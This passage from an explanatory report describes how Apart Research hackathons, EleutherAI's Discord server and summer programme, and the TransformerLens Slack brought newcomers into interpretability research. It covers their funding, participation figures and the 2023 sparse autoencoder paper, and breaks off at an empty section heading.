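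Researchers are still arguing about how to measure side effects. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined another common test set, ZsRE, with Meta's Llama 3 model. Only about a third of the sampled questions had a reference answer that matched the unedited model's own answer. When the two differ, a low score may reflect errors the model already made as well as damage from the edit. The Neighbourhood Score has a milder form of this weakness, since even the unedited GPT-J scored only 0.83. NKL avoids it by using the unedited model's behaviour as the reference.

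### Hackathon, Studio and Fellowship

Apart later turned the route from weekend project to paper into a formal programme. In 2023 the only step after a hackathon was the Fellowship. In late 2024 Apart added the Studio, a shorter stage between the two, to make the process more efficient.

| Stage | Length | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | 48 hours | A short research report |
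| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | A research proposal based on the report |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | A paper for peer review |

Fellows work remotely and part-time, with a project manager, mentors and computing resources. Apart Research says this suits mid-career people who cannot move or leave a job for a conventional fellowship. At each stage, it selects people based on the research they have produced rather than their CVs.

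Most entrants never get past the first stage, as Apart Research intends. It describes its process as a funnel and calls dropping people after a hackathon or Studio a feature. Adding people to a hackathon costs little, but supervising a researcher for months is expensive, so Apart concentrates its staff on the projects it thinks most promising. Everyone else keeps their report and some research experience.

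The argument depends on a weekend's work being a good predictor of several months' work, and Apart has offered little evidence that it is. The judging at the early interpretability events gives some reason for doubt, since judges and participants often disagreed about the best entries, and an entry's score could be based on only a few ratings. Someone who had a bad weekend, or who needed more than 48 hours to get going, might still make a good researcher.

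### The funnel in numbers

In November 2025 Apart Research reported more than 5,000 hackathon participants, 485 reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at over 20 organisations. These totals give the following rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who became fellows | 105 / 5,000 | 2.1% |
| Participants who got a placement | 30 / 5,000 | 0.6% |
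| Reports for each peer-reviewed paper | 485 / 22 | 22 |
| Fellows for each peer-reviewed paper | 105 / 22 | 4.8 |
| Placements for each 100 fellows | 30 / 105 | 29 |

The last figure may not equal a fellow's chance of finding a job, because some of those placed may have gone straight from a hackathon and the most recent fellows had little time to publish or change career. The totals also cover every theme Apart has worked on, not only interpretability.

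Apart Research's participant and event counts vary from page to page. Its mid-2025 funding appeal listed 3,500 participants and 42 events. Its profile on the event site Meetup, which advertised a hackathon for the end of January, listed more than 6,000 participants and 55 events.

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | Meetup profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 6,000+ |
| Events | 42 | 45 | 55 |
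| Fellows | 105 | 105 | not given |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 26 | 30 | not given |

Some of the growth is real. The largest event, held the same weekend as the November post, had over 1,000 participants. But the event counts do not add up, since Apart Research said in November that it had run five hackathons since June, which should have raised the total from 42 to 47. The paper count is also suspicious, because it stayed at 22 even though the November post mentions a paper accepted since June at the main NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. The participant total was apparently newer than the paper total, which makes the rates look worse than they were. With the mid-2025 figures, 3.0% of participants became fellows.

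Comparable programmes publish even less. EleutherAI, for example, credits its summer research programme with at least four workshop papers.

### What it costs

Apart Research estimates that a hackathon for 300 or more people costs about $12,500, or at most $42 per participant. It estimates that supporting one person in the Studio costs $1,000 and supporting one fellow costs $5,000. Several months earlier, it had quoted $50,000 for three hackathons, or about $16,700 each, and $200 for three participants, or about $67 each. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave Apart two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per event. The grant page does not break down the total, so it may cover staff time that Apart's later estimates leave out.

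Based on the unit costs and the funnel, a paper costs roughly $38,000. Finding one fellow takes 48 participants at $42 each, or about $2,000. The Studio and the Fellowship add $6,000 per fellow, and each paper takes 4.8 fellows. Apart's own appeal offered four papers for $100,000, or $25,000 each. Dividing Apart's whole annual budget of $954,800 by the 10 to 15 papers it planned gives $64,000 to $95,000 per paper, though the budget also pays for hackathons and for helping people into jobs. None of these figures accounts for papers that the fellows would have written anyway.

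The Bogotá site of a 2026 Apart hackathon published much more detailed accounts. The event had 17 physical sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and covered AI safety, security and governance. In Bogotá, 33 people came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a total of 11 reports. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant and about $310 per report. Nearly half of the money was spent on food.

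Those sums exclude the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, and the organiser's own time, which was unpaid. The organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, concluded that time was the main constraint. With 179 applicants, there was no shortage of people. Bogotá's teams made 5% of the 216 submissions and won four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions. Having expert mentors on site all weekend may have helped, and the organiser believed no other site had them.

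### Whether the events recruited anyone

Apart surveyed participants at the end of its first hackathons. Among the 28 people who answered after the November 2022 event, the average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. They rated their likelihood of telling friends interested in AI safety about the event at nine out of ten on average. For the language-model hackathon in September, the organisers reported an average rise of 12.5% in participants' chance of working in alignment, but did not say how many people had answered or whether they meant percentage points. November's rise was 7.5 percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms, so the two events may have had similar effects or quite different ones.

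These numbers are weak evidence that the hackathons recruited people. The starting value of 52.5% shows that participants were strongly self-selected. People who spend a weekend at an interpretability hackathon are already interested in the subject, and some would have entered the field anyway.

The 28 respondents were also only 40% of the roughly 70 people who submitted a project. Those who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to fill in the form. If the other 42 did not change their minds, the average rise among submitters was 3 percentage points rather than 7.5. If each of the 42 became 5 points less likely to work on interpretability, the average change was zero. People who signed up but never submitted anything may have been the most discouraged.

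The survey also measured intentions, and the organisers collected the answers right after an exciting weekend. Both percentages seem to come from this post-event survey, so respondents may have had to remember how likely they had felt on Friday. Asking participants a year later what they were working on would have been more informative.

Even with perfect answers, an evaluator would have needed to know what similar people do without a hackathon to learn what attending one changes. Apart let everyone in, so it had no rejected applicants to compare with, and people who signed up but did not come differ from those who did. Apart could make a better comparison at the later stages, between the careers of people who narrowly won a Studio place and those of people who narrowly missed one. The two groups would be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in what they did next would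 be good evidence that the programme mattered.

No outsider appears to have published an evaluation. Apart Research's own impact report, from the summer of 2025, relies heavily on individual stories. Philip Quirke, who had worked in IT with no experience of AI, became a research lead at Martian and produced five papers. Luke Marks, who later joined Anthropic as a research fellow, estimated that the Fellowship had saved him 1.5 to 2 years. His estimate is unusual in addressing what would have happened otherwise, but it is still one person's guess, and Apart chose which stories to publish.

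Hoelscher-Obermaier, who won a hackathon prize for the loud facts in 2022, was Apart's research director by 2025. Clement Neo, who helped find the "an" neuron, was by then working part-time for Apart and as a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute. Their hackathon projects clearly led to further work, but Hoelscher-Obermaier already had a doctorate in quantum optics and had worked as an AI engineer at several startups, so it is hard to know how much the hackathon contributed to that later career.

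### The 2025 shortfall

Apart nearly ran out of money in mid-2025, with its funding due to end in June. Its number of fellows had grown from 17 to 35 during 2024. In the year before the shortfall, it raised about $680,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy.

Apart Research sought $954,800 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to cover the next 12 months. That was 40% more than it had raised in the previous 12 months, and 73% of it would pay eight full-time staff. Half the sum would keep the programmes going until the end of the year. With $120,000, Apart would survive but would have to cut staff and close all its programmes.

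A former hackathon participant questioned the appeal in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *why is apart research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The participant, who had given Apart about $300 the previous December, still thought the hackathons were an important way into AI safety, but asked whether major funders had withdrawn, why Apart had no cash reserve and whether it had hired too fast. The Manifund page had attracted only $346 by then. One commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had pulled out and other funders had followed. Another thought funders might be losing interest in programmes for people early in their careers.

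Apart denied in its reply that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn anything. It said the immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which it had expected to renew its support. According to Apart, its application was the second-highest rated of those its grant manager handled, and the fund turned it down for lack of money. That rating is the closest thing in the exchange to an outside judgement of Apart's work, but Apart itself reported it. Apart accepted part of the criticism about growth. It had assumed in its planning that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and conceded that it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.

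Apart also corrected what it called misunderstandings about its work. It said that most of its labour went into the research programme rather than the hackathons, and that 30% to 40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical professionals. It explained that most of its earliest papers were on interpretability because of its former research director's interests, but that its aim was to explore neglected research topics. By 2025, much of its work was on evaluating AI systems and on dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users.

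Apart's totals are difficult to use as a measure of growth in mechanistic interpretability because Apart does not divide its 105 fellows or 30 placements by subject. The two papers from November 2022 belong to the field, and some of the placements do too. Apart counted four at Martian, including research leads for the company's new mechanistic interpretability team. Martian had also partnered with Apart on the router hackathon, so the event served the company's recruitment as well as its research.

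Apart survived, but by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the appeal. Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor, and had also begun building Seldon, which Apart described as a for-profit sister organisation. Apart held its largest hackathon ever in November, but said that without more funding it could not support all its qualified applicants.

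## EleutherAI's Discord: research in an open chat server

Unlike Apart Research's hackathons, which gave newcomers a theme and a weekend to work on it, EleutherAI's Discord server runs all year and has no prizes or judges. Discord is a chat platform where groups divide their servers into channels by topic. EleutherAI's members use their server to plan research, share results and argue about both, and anyone who joins can read the discussions.

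### From copying GPT-3 to studying models

EleutherAI's Discord server began as a side project to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 without publishing its weights. That summer Connor Leahy read a paper that made training such a model look almost feasible, and he began planning the project with others on Shawn Presser's Discord server. Leahy still had free access to TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, from an earlier project on GPT-2. The group discussed the plan so much that it moved to its own server in July, according to EleutherAI's (2021) light-hearted history of its first year. The founders first called the server LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, the Greek word for liberty.

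Members worked unpaid, on donated computers. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply graphics processors in return for public thanks, a version of the model that would be easier to run, and free publication of the weights. EleutherAI released models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, one with 6 billion that June and one with 20 billion in February 2022. By the group's own account, each was the largest public English model of its type at the time. The largest had about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

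EleutherAI's members already intended to study such models. In the 2021 history, they described building them as a first step towards the research they wanted to do, and gave AI alignment as their main motive. Alignment initially had one channel. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, by the group's later leaders, describes how that grew into many channels, alongside reading groups that included one on interpretability. Interest in alignment eventually led the founders to work elsewhere. Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture, an alignment company, and Leo Gao went to OpenAI.

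The remaining leaders thought interpretability suited the server because people who already knew machine learning could pick it up easily. EleutherAI could also work with larger models than most outsiders could. Two early projects had their own channels, #interpreting-across-time and #interpreting-across-depth.

By early 2023 many of EleutherAI's core volunteers had left for jobs or new organisations, and few of the others could keep up research on top of a 40-hour working week. EleutherAI therefore formed a non-profit research institute, funded by donations and grants, while keeping its Discord server open to everyone. It reported that more than 20 regular contributors were now doing research full-time.

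The institute also shifted its focus to interpretability, alignment and how models learn. Its leaders explained that they had trained large models because outsiders could not otherwise get access to them, and that other groups were now releasing such models. EleutherAI still trained models, but increasingly to study them. The Pythia suite of 2023 included saved copies of each model from throughout its training and a record of the order of its training data. Members also developed the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens.

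### How a project runs in public

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five of the group's researchers, gives the fullest description of how the group works. Anyone who takes part in EleutherAI may call themselves a member, without formally joining. All conversations on the server are open, except those in a few administrative channels. Some channels are for general discussion and others are for particular projects.

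A project usually starts when a new paper or an earlier project raises a question that someone wants to answer. That person runs the first experiments alone. If the results attract interest, other members volunteer to help, and the team can request time on EleutherAI's shared computers. A busy project may get its own channel, which other people read to keep up with the work and where they sometimes offer help. EleutherAI announces finished projects to the whole server.

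Other open research groups worked more privately at the time. BigScience, an international collaboration that built a large language model, used an invitation-only Slack. LAION, which produces public image datasets, had an open Discord server but did much of its research on a second, private one.

Phang and colleagues believed that working in public had several benefits. Researchers elsewhere who faced similar problems joined in with advice. Discord's casual tone made people more willing to share half-proven ideas and negative results, which rarely reach journals. Members wrote nearly everything down and seldom used video calls, so a newcomer could search old conversations to see how a project had developed. Phang and colleagues also reported that a few people with little computer science background and no research experience had become core contributors or project leaders within weeks.

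That last claim rests on anecdotes, and all five researchers belonged to the group they were describing, but members' stories make it plausible. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the server during a paper discussion on another server, watched from a distance, and later credited friends he made there with helping him find his first stable job. By 2023 he was one of three people running the institute. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent a month collecting and cleaning data. But these stories come from people who stayed, and EleutherAI has not published figures on how many newcomers left without contributing.

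Phang and colleagues also acknowledged drawbacks. Projects slowed when volunteers lost interest, delivered late or never finished. Other researchers could take an idea from an open channel and publish it without credit, and a company or well-funded laboratory could carry it out faster. EleutherAI tried to protect its claims by citing members' tweets and describing unpublished findings on its blog. This did not always work, and the group decided to accept that. Members could also post information that helps people cause harm. EleutherAI weighed such risks before releasing a model, but it could not vet every message, so it relied on members' judgement.

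The 2022 account listed interpretability among the group's research topics but described this work as still unpublished. The best-known interpretability paper from the server appeared a year later.

### A forum report on made-up data

The idea behind that paper came from Conjecture, Leahy and Black's new company. Anthropic had recently argued that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, would explain why neurons are polysemantic. It works only if few features are active at once, because otherwise they would interfere with one another. Researchers still needed a way to recover the directions.

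In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* as an interim report. They tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of a few of these directions in varying strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the activations alone, then checked whether its learned features matched the true ones.

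Their score was the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_k cos(f_k, g)

Here g runs over the G true features and f_k is the k-th learned feature. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The formula takes each true feature's highest cosine with any learned feature, then averages these values. An MMCS near 1 means the autoencoder has found nearly all the true features.

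The autoencoder found nearly all the features that generated the data. This slightly surprised the team, because the autoencoder could have learned different features that still rebuilt the data well. The method worked across a wide range of settings, including autoencoders with up to about eight times as many features as the data contained.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can calculate this score for one. The team proposed indirect signs of success, such as agreement between autoencoders of different sizes. They reasoned that there are many wrong sets of features but only one right set, so two autoencoders that agree have probably both found the true features. When they applied these checks to a small six-layer model of their own, the results looked too different from the artificial case to interpret. They published anyway so that others could start working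 on the problem.

### From a chat thread to a preprint

Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai, who later announced Apart's hackathon on computational mechanics, each reproduced the artificial-data result, as did members of the team that went on to write the 2023 paper. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so those team members published their own version for others to use.

In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in EleutherAI's channel for community research projects, and the work moved to the server. Cunningham did most of it with Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs over about four months. Robert Huben was also a co-author, as was Sharkey, who had moved to the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They posted the results as a preprint in September.

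For this paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They worked mainly on the residual stream. For each activation x, the autoencoder calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the learned features. The list c states how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up the features in those strengths. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

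L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a constant α times the sum of the feature strengths. It penalizes every feature used, so the autoencoder learns to use few. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, well within the means of a volunteer project.

### What the team measured

The team first asked whether the features were easier to understand than the alternatives. Reading thousands of them by hand would have been impractical, so they used a scoring method that OpenAI researchers had just published. They showed GPT-4 five short passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. They then gave the description to GPT-3.5, which had to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions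 and the real activations, with 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones. The first five features in one layer scored as follows:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that start with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
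| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These five average 0.31, so even the better descriptions predicted the activations only loosely. The team also compared autoencoder features with those from other methods, using 150 features per method. In the early layers, autoencoder features scored well above random directions, the model's own coordinates and two standard statistical techniques, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer.

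The scores give little evidence about whether the model itself uses the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and those with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a good score alone cannot prove that an autoencoder has found something a model learned.

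The second test is better protected against this problem because it measures the effect on a behaviour. The team gave Pythia sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the natural next word is "Bob". They ran a second version with a different name, say Vanessa, in place of Bob, and saved the activations of its features. Then they ran the original sentence and changed only a few features to their values from the Vanessa run:

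x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here cⱼ is the strength of feature j in the Bob run, c̄ⱼ is its strength in the Vanessa run, and fⱼ is its direction. The sum includes only the chosen features. This is activation patching at a finer scale than copying whole layers or heads. The team used KL divergence to measure how closely the patched model's predictions matched those of the Vanessa run. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the same kind of measure for side effects.

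The team needed fewer and smaller changes to reach a given match with autoencoder features than with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the penalty seems to matter. However, the sparser autoencoders could not match the Vanessa run as closely in the end because they lost some information when rebuilding the activations.

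The paper also examines individual features. One responds almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Two others respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as "I'll" and "don't". The team had searched for an apostrophe feature using a sentence that contained an apostrophe, so the result illustrates what an autoencoder can find rather than what a typical feature looks like.

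The method still had two weaknesses. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the information lost in reconstruction made the model's predictions much worse. The method also worked poorly on MLPs, where many features never activated.

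An appendix weakens one argument in the forum report. As the team raised α, the autoencoder used fewer features and its error rose smoothly. If one decomposition were correct, they would have expected a visible bend in the curve where the autoencoder reached it. They took the lack of a bend as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations, but said that many more experiments would be needed to confirm this. If they are right, two autoencoders can disagree and both be useful.

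### Comments, a workshop and a conference

The team announced the preprint on the Alignment Forum and invited readers to a new channel, #unsupervised-interp, on EleutherAI's server. One reader commented that the paper had no related work section, cited mostly other AI safety teams, and had missed a body of academic research on sparse networks. The reader listed seven papers. A team member conceded that this suggested a big hole in their knowledge and promised to add more background. A later version has a related work section that cites three of the seven. The comment did not change any experiment, but it led the team to fill a gap that a conference reviewer might have pointed out.

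Cunningham and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2024. The conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) lists Huben first, whereas the preprint had listed Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs first as equal contributors.

Meanwhile, the channel was attracting people. In a follow-up post with ideas for further research, Logan Riggs again invited researchers to join it. One commenter said they would get in touch through Discord. Another asked for trained autoencoders to download, and Riggs replied that some were already available and that the team planned more. He also reported that the team had reduced information loss by training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

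Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders in October 2023 and acknowledged the forum reports and the preprint. Its researchers trained on 8 billion data points, while the EleutherAI team had used at most 50 million activations per run. The volunteers had reached similar conclusions a few weeks earlier with far less computing power.

### Who deserved the credit

EleutherAI lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among its own research on its website. In late 2023, Stella Biderman, who led the institute, mentioned the paper on LessWrong as one of the projects that had interested Open Philanthropy in funding EleutherAI. This surprised a reader who had thought that people at Apollo Research did most of the work and that EleutherAI had only provided computing, much as OpenAI had provided credits for GPT-4.

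Biderman answered that the project had grown out of Cunningham's thread on the server and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. EleutherAI offers that option to any volunteer on a project it organises. By then the server had a channel for follow-up work involving more than half a dozen people. The reader accepted that it was reasonable to mention the paper.

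The reader was wrong about Apollo, since Sharkey was the only author who listed it. But the three affiliations do not settle how much EleutherAI contributed, because a volunteer can choose one without being on its payroll. The acknowledgements and the methods give a better idea:

| Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Conjecture | The earlier forum report |
| EleutherAI | The channel, computing donated by CoreWeave, the Pythia models, the training text and comments from staff |
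| MATS | Support for Cunningham through its training programme |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Support for Riggs |
| Open Philanthropy | A grant to Huben |
| OpenAI | Credits for the models that described and scored features |

EleutherAI therefore contributed much more than computing, but it did not originate the idea, and other organisations supported the people who did much of the work. Credit is often hard to assign in open communities. A university can usually claim a paper because it employs the researchers, but a server contributes tools, advice and introductions, which are hard to weigh.

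Funders had disagreed about what kind of organisation EleutherAI was. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka recalled that the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected an application from EleutherAI because its work looked mostly like research into making AI more capable. The fund was willing to consider alignment research by some of the same people, and it later supported Riggs.

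Open Philanthropy came to a different view. Biderman wrote that some of its staff had been surprised to find they shared EleutherAI's interests, but that the application had then been easy. She described a grant of $2.6 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's own record lists $2,642,273 over four years, to support Nora Belrose, then EleutherAI's head of interpretability, and to let her hire other researchers. The grant was about 20 times as large as the two Open Philanthropy grants that paid for Apart's hackathons.

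### Too many newcomers, too few ways in

The autoencoder project suited the server because Cunningham arrived with a question, a method and collaborators. Most newcomers had none of these. Phang and colleagues had written in 2022 that beginners could easily join existing projects, but the organisers of a later summer programme said that people who wanted to help kept arriving, often without any research experience, and that there was no system for introducing them to the work. Someone may follow the discussion in an active project channel and still not know which task is free or whom to ask.

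*Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* proposed a separate server for such projects. A commenter pointed out that EleutherAI's interpretability channels were already quite active, but the proposer wanted a way to get people started on specific problems.

EleutherAI has not made its server more suitable for beginners. It now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, because the discussion is meant for researchers. It has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month, so staff could not mentor everyone individually.

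The Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) aimed to give beginners a separate route. The idea came up in the server's #off-topic channel, and the organisers planned it as a hackathon-style event, though it lasted a month instead of a weekend. With no budget, they collected 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, Apart, the AI company Cohere and elsewhere, and announced the programme on 7 July 2025. According to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open Science*, applications closed on 21 July and the work ran through August.

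The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. After what they called a somewhat chaotic review, they accepted 142 people, or at most 28% of applicants. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants, or 70% of those accepted, were still active at the end. EleutherAI considered this surprisingly good and predicted a lower rate for the next year.

Some teams continued for months afterwards, and at least four papers got into workshops or similar conference sessions. The papers list 27 authors, including mentors, and most of the participants among them were publishing for the first time.

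Little of this published work was about interpretability. One paper is about continuing piano music, another about compressing audio for language models, and a third about the poor spatial understanding of models that process images. The fourth comes closest, proposing an "interpretable guardrail" against false answers. None mainly explains how a model carries out a task.

The programme may still have helped individuals enter the field. One participant, a physicist, worked on automated interpretability at SOAR and went straight on to a MATS fellowship. The physicist believed SOAR had made the difference in how the application looked. But EleutherAI selected the testimonials it published, and the physicist had already chosen an interpretability project.

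### The 2026 edition

EleutherAI's 2026 *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects over five weeks, with nine in interpretability, three in safety and four in applications. The projects advertised between 26 and 71 places in total, so even with every place filled, the programme would have been half the size of the first.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 16, of which nine on interpretability |
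| Places | 142 accepted | 26 to 71 advertised |
| Papers listed | Four | Three so far |

The category is broad. One project tests how reliably researchers can translate a model's representation of an astronomical object from one sky survey to another, which involves a network's internal values but not how it computes. Only four projects are labelled "mechanistic interpretability", and together they have at most 12 places. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI mentors three of them alone and the fourth with a colleague, so the number of people SOAR can train in mechanistic interpretability depends heavily on one mentor's time.

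In one of Paulo's projects, participants train several autoencoders on the same small Pythia model from different random starting points and measure how many features they share. Two earlier studies reached different results, and the project aims to find out why. Another project uses openly available models to try to reproduce Anthropic's work on turning activations into written explanations.

EleutherAI has listed three workshop papers from 2026 so far. One is about choosing prompts that prevent a model from picking up unwanted traits in training, and another connects astronomical data to a language model. The third, on whether astronomical models can predict their own failures, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretability for scientific discovery. None comes from the four mechanistic interpretability projects, although their participants may still be writing up results.

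SOAR accepts people without research experience, but nearly all its projects require some Python, and the expected workload ranges from six to 30 hours a week. That makes it harder to enter than Apart's early hackathons, which welcomed people who could not code. Participants in one autoencoder project also need to be comfortable with SAELens or TransformerLens, whose users mostly get help in the open-source Slack.

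## The open-source Slack and smaller project servers

EleutherAI's server began with an attempt to train a large model. The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability workspace on Slack grew around Neel Nanda's software library, TransformerLens. In 2023 Victor Levoso, an organiser of the June 2026 hackathon, set up a separate Discord server for people who wanted to work on interpretability but had no project.

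### How a library found its own contributors

Two commands in TransformerLens load GPT-2 and return its predictions and internal activations. Users can also attach functions that edit, remove or replace an activation while the model runs, so activation patching takes only a few lines of code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field and its tools, still calls the library a key practical tool for such experiments.

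Nanda also used the documentation to recruit, with a note that the bar for entry is low, a request to try an open problem, and links to tutorials and a glossary. A gallery shows work done with the library. Its eight main entries include Foote's neuron graphs, which started at Apart's November 2022 hackathon, and EleutherAI's tuned lens. Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of the eight, so the gallery reflects Nanda's contacts as well as how widely the library was used.

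The gallery's short list of user examples includes a set of scripts by Joseph Bloom for studying decision transformers, which are transformers trained to choose actions. Bloom had studied computational biology and statistics, and went through the training programmes ARENA and MATS. He became the maintainer of TransformerLens, a job that Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now share, and Nanda lists him as co-author in the library's citation. Bloom later co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research, and now runs a team of mainly interpretability researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. ARENA and MATS may have mattered as much to his career as his work on the library.

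Users had good reasons to want help. *nnterp* (2025), a paper on a rival tool, explains that TransformerLens rebuilt each transformer design from scratch. This gave the same part the same name in every model, but someone had to write code for each new design, and the copy could differ subtly from the original. NNsight, another library, works directly on the versions distributed by Hugging Face, the main host of open models, so its users get the original model's exact behaviour but have to learn different names for the same part in different models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, and those of Meta's Llama are at `model.model.layers`.

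The older version of TransformerLens also adjusted a model's weights when loading it, partly by centring them. Centring the weights that produce the token scores shifts all the scores at a position by the same amount. This does not affect the predictions, because the model turns a score sᵢ into a probability by

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a model's predictions, because the constant cancels in the softmax. A newcomer who compared the TransformerLens and Hugging Face versions of a model could therefore find different scores but identical predictions, and reasonably suspect a bug. Version 3 of TransformerLens keeps Hugging Face's weights by default and has a compatibility mode that reproduces the old numbers. This version can load more than 9,000 models, compared with just over 50 in an earlier release.

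### Issues for faults, Slack for discussion

According to the library's documentation, users should check whether someone has already answered a concrete problem before reporting it as an issue, a public, searchable thread attached to the code on the hosting site GitHub. Slack is for showing projects, getting a maintainer's opinion before making a substantial contribution, and discussions that need more back and forth, such as whether to support an important new use.

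Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features that sparse autoencoders find, has its own channel in the workspace. Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact* page describes a different division of work.

| Matter | TransformerLens | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | GitHub issue | GitHub issue |
| Request for a new feature | GitHub issue, or Slack for an important new use | GitHub issue |
| Quick question | GitHub issue | Slack |
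| Offer to contribute or collaborate | Slack for substantial contributions | Email |
| Private or urgent matter | No separate route | Email |

Quick questions about TransformerLens should end up on GitHub, where anyone with the same problem can find the answers, while those about Neuronpedia go into Slack, where only workspace members can see them. TransformerLens's larger decisions are less well recorded, however, because a maintainer may approve or discourage a contribution in Slack before anyone writes public code.

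Developers of SAELens, the library for training sparse autoencoders, also use the workspace to find contributors. In the documentation for version 6, Bloom and Chanin direct people to Slack for help loading autoencoders they created with other software, and ask anyone who writes a good loader to contribute it to SAELens. When TransformerLens 2.0 dropped its code for sparse autoencoders and the developers began moving it to SAELens, users of either library could still ask about it in the shared workspace.

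In a LessWrong comment, Bloom answered a question about how a program could fetch data from Neuronpedia, which had no documentation for this yet. Bloom pasted in a message that a colleague had recently written to someone else. It explained how to change a feature's web address to get its data, and asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop, since the colleague would rather send them a bulk copy. Bloom then suggested that the reader join the Slack and post similar questions in its Neuronpedia or Sparse Autoencoder channels. The comment made a private answer public, but Bloom's advice meant that later answers would probably stay inside the Slack.

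### What outsiders can know about the Slack

The tools' documentation doesn't include a founding date or membership count for the workspace. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it as their example of the Slack groups where researchers shared work until mid-2023. Nanda opened the TransformerLens repository in August 2022, so the workspace probably began between then and mid-2023.

The Slack's conversations are not public, so its influence has to be inferred from what people have written elsewhere. The evidence that it became the usual place for technical help is fairly good, because the developers of three tools send users there and Bloom did so in public. Copying a project on GitHub also copies its front page, so invitations to the Slack spread with the code. One copy of SAE Lens still invites users there for support.

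The evidence that the workspace changed research is much weaker. Papers whose acknowledgements credit it with a co-author or comments on a draft are hard to find, but people often leave out that kind of help, so the Slack may have started many collaborations or very few. Saphra and Wiegreffe's account supports the claim that researchers shared findings there, but not that particular findings depended on the workspace.

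### A Discord server for people without a project

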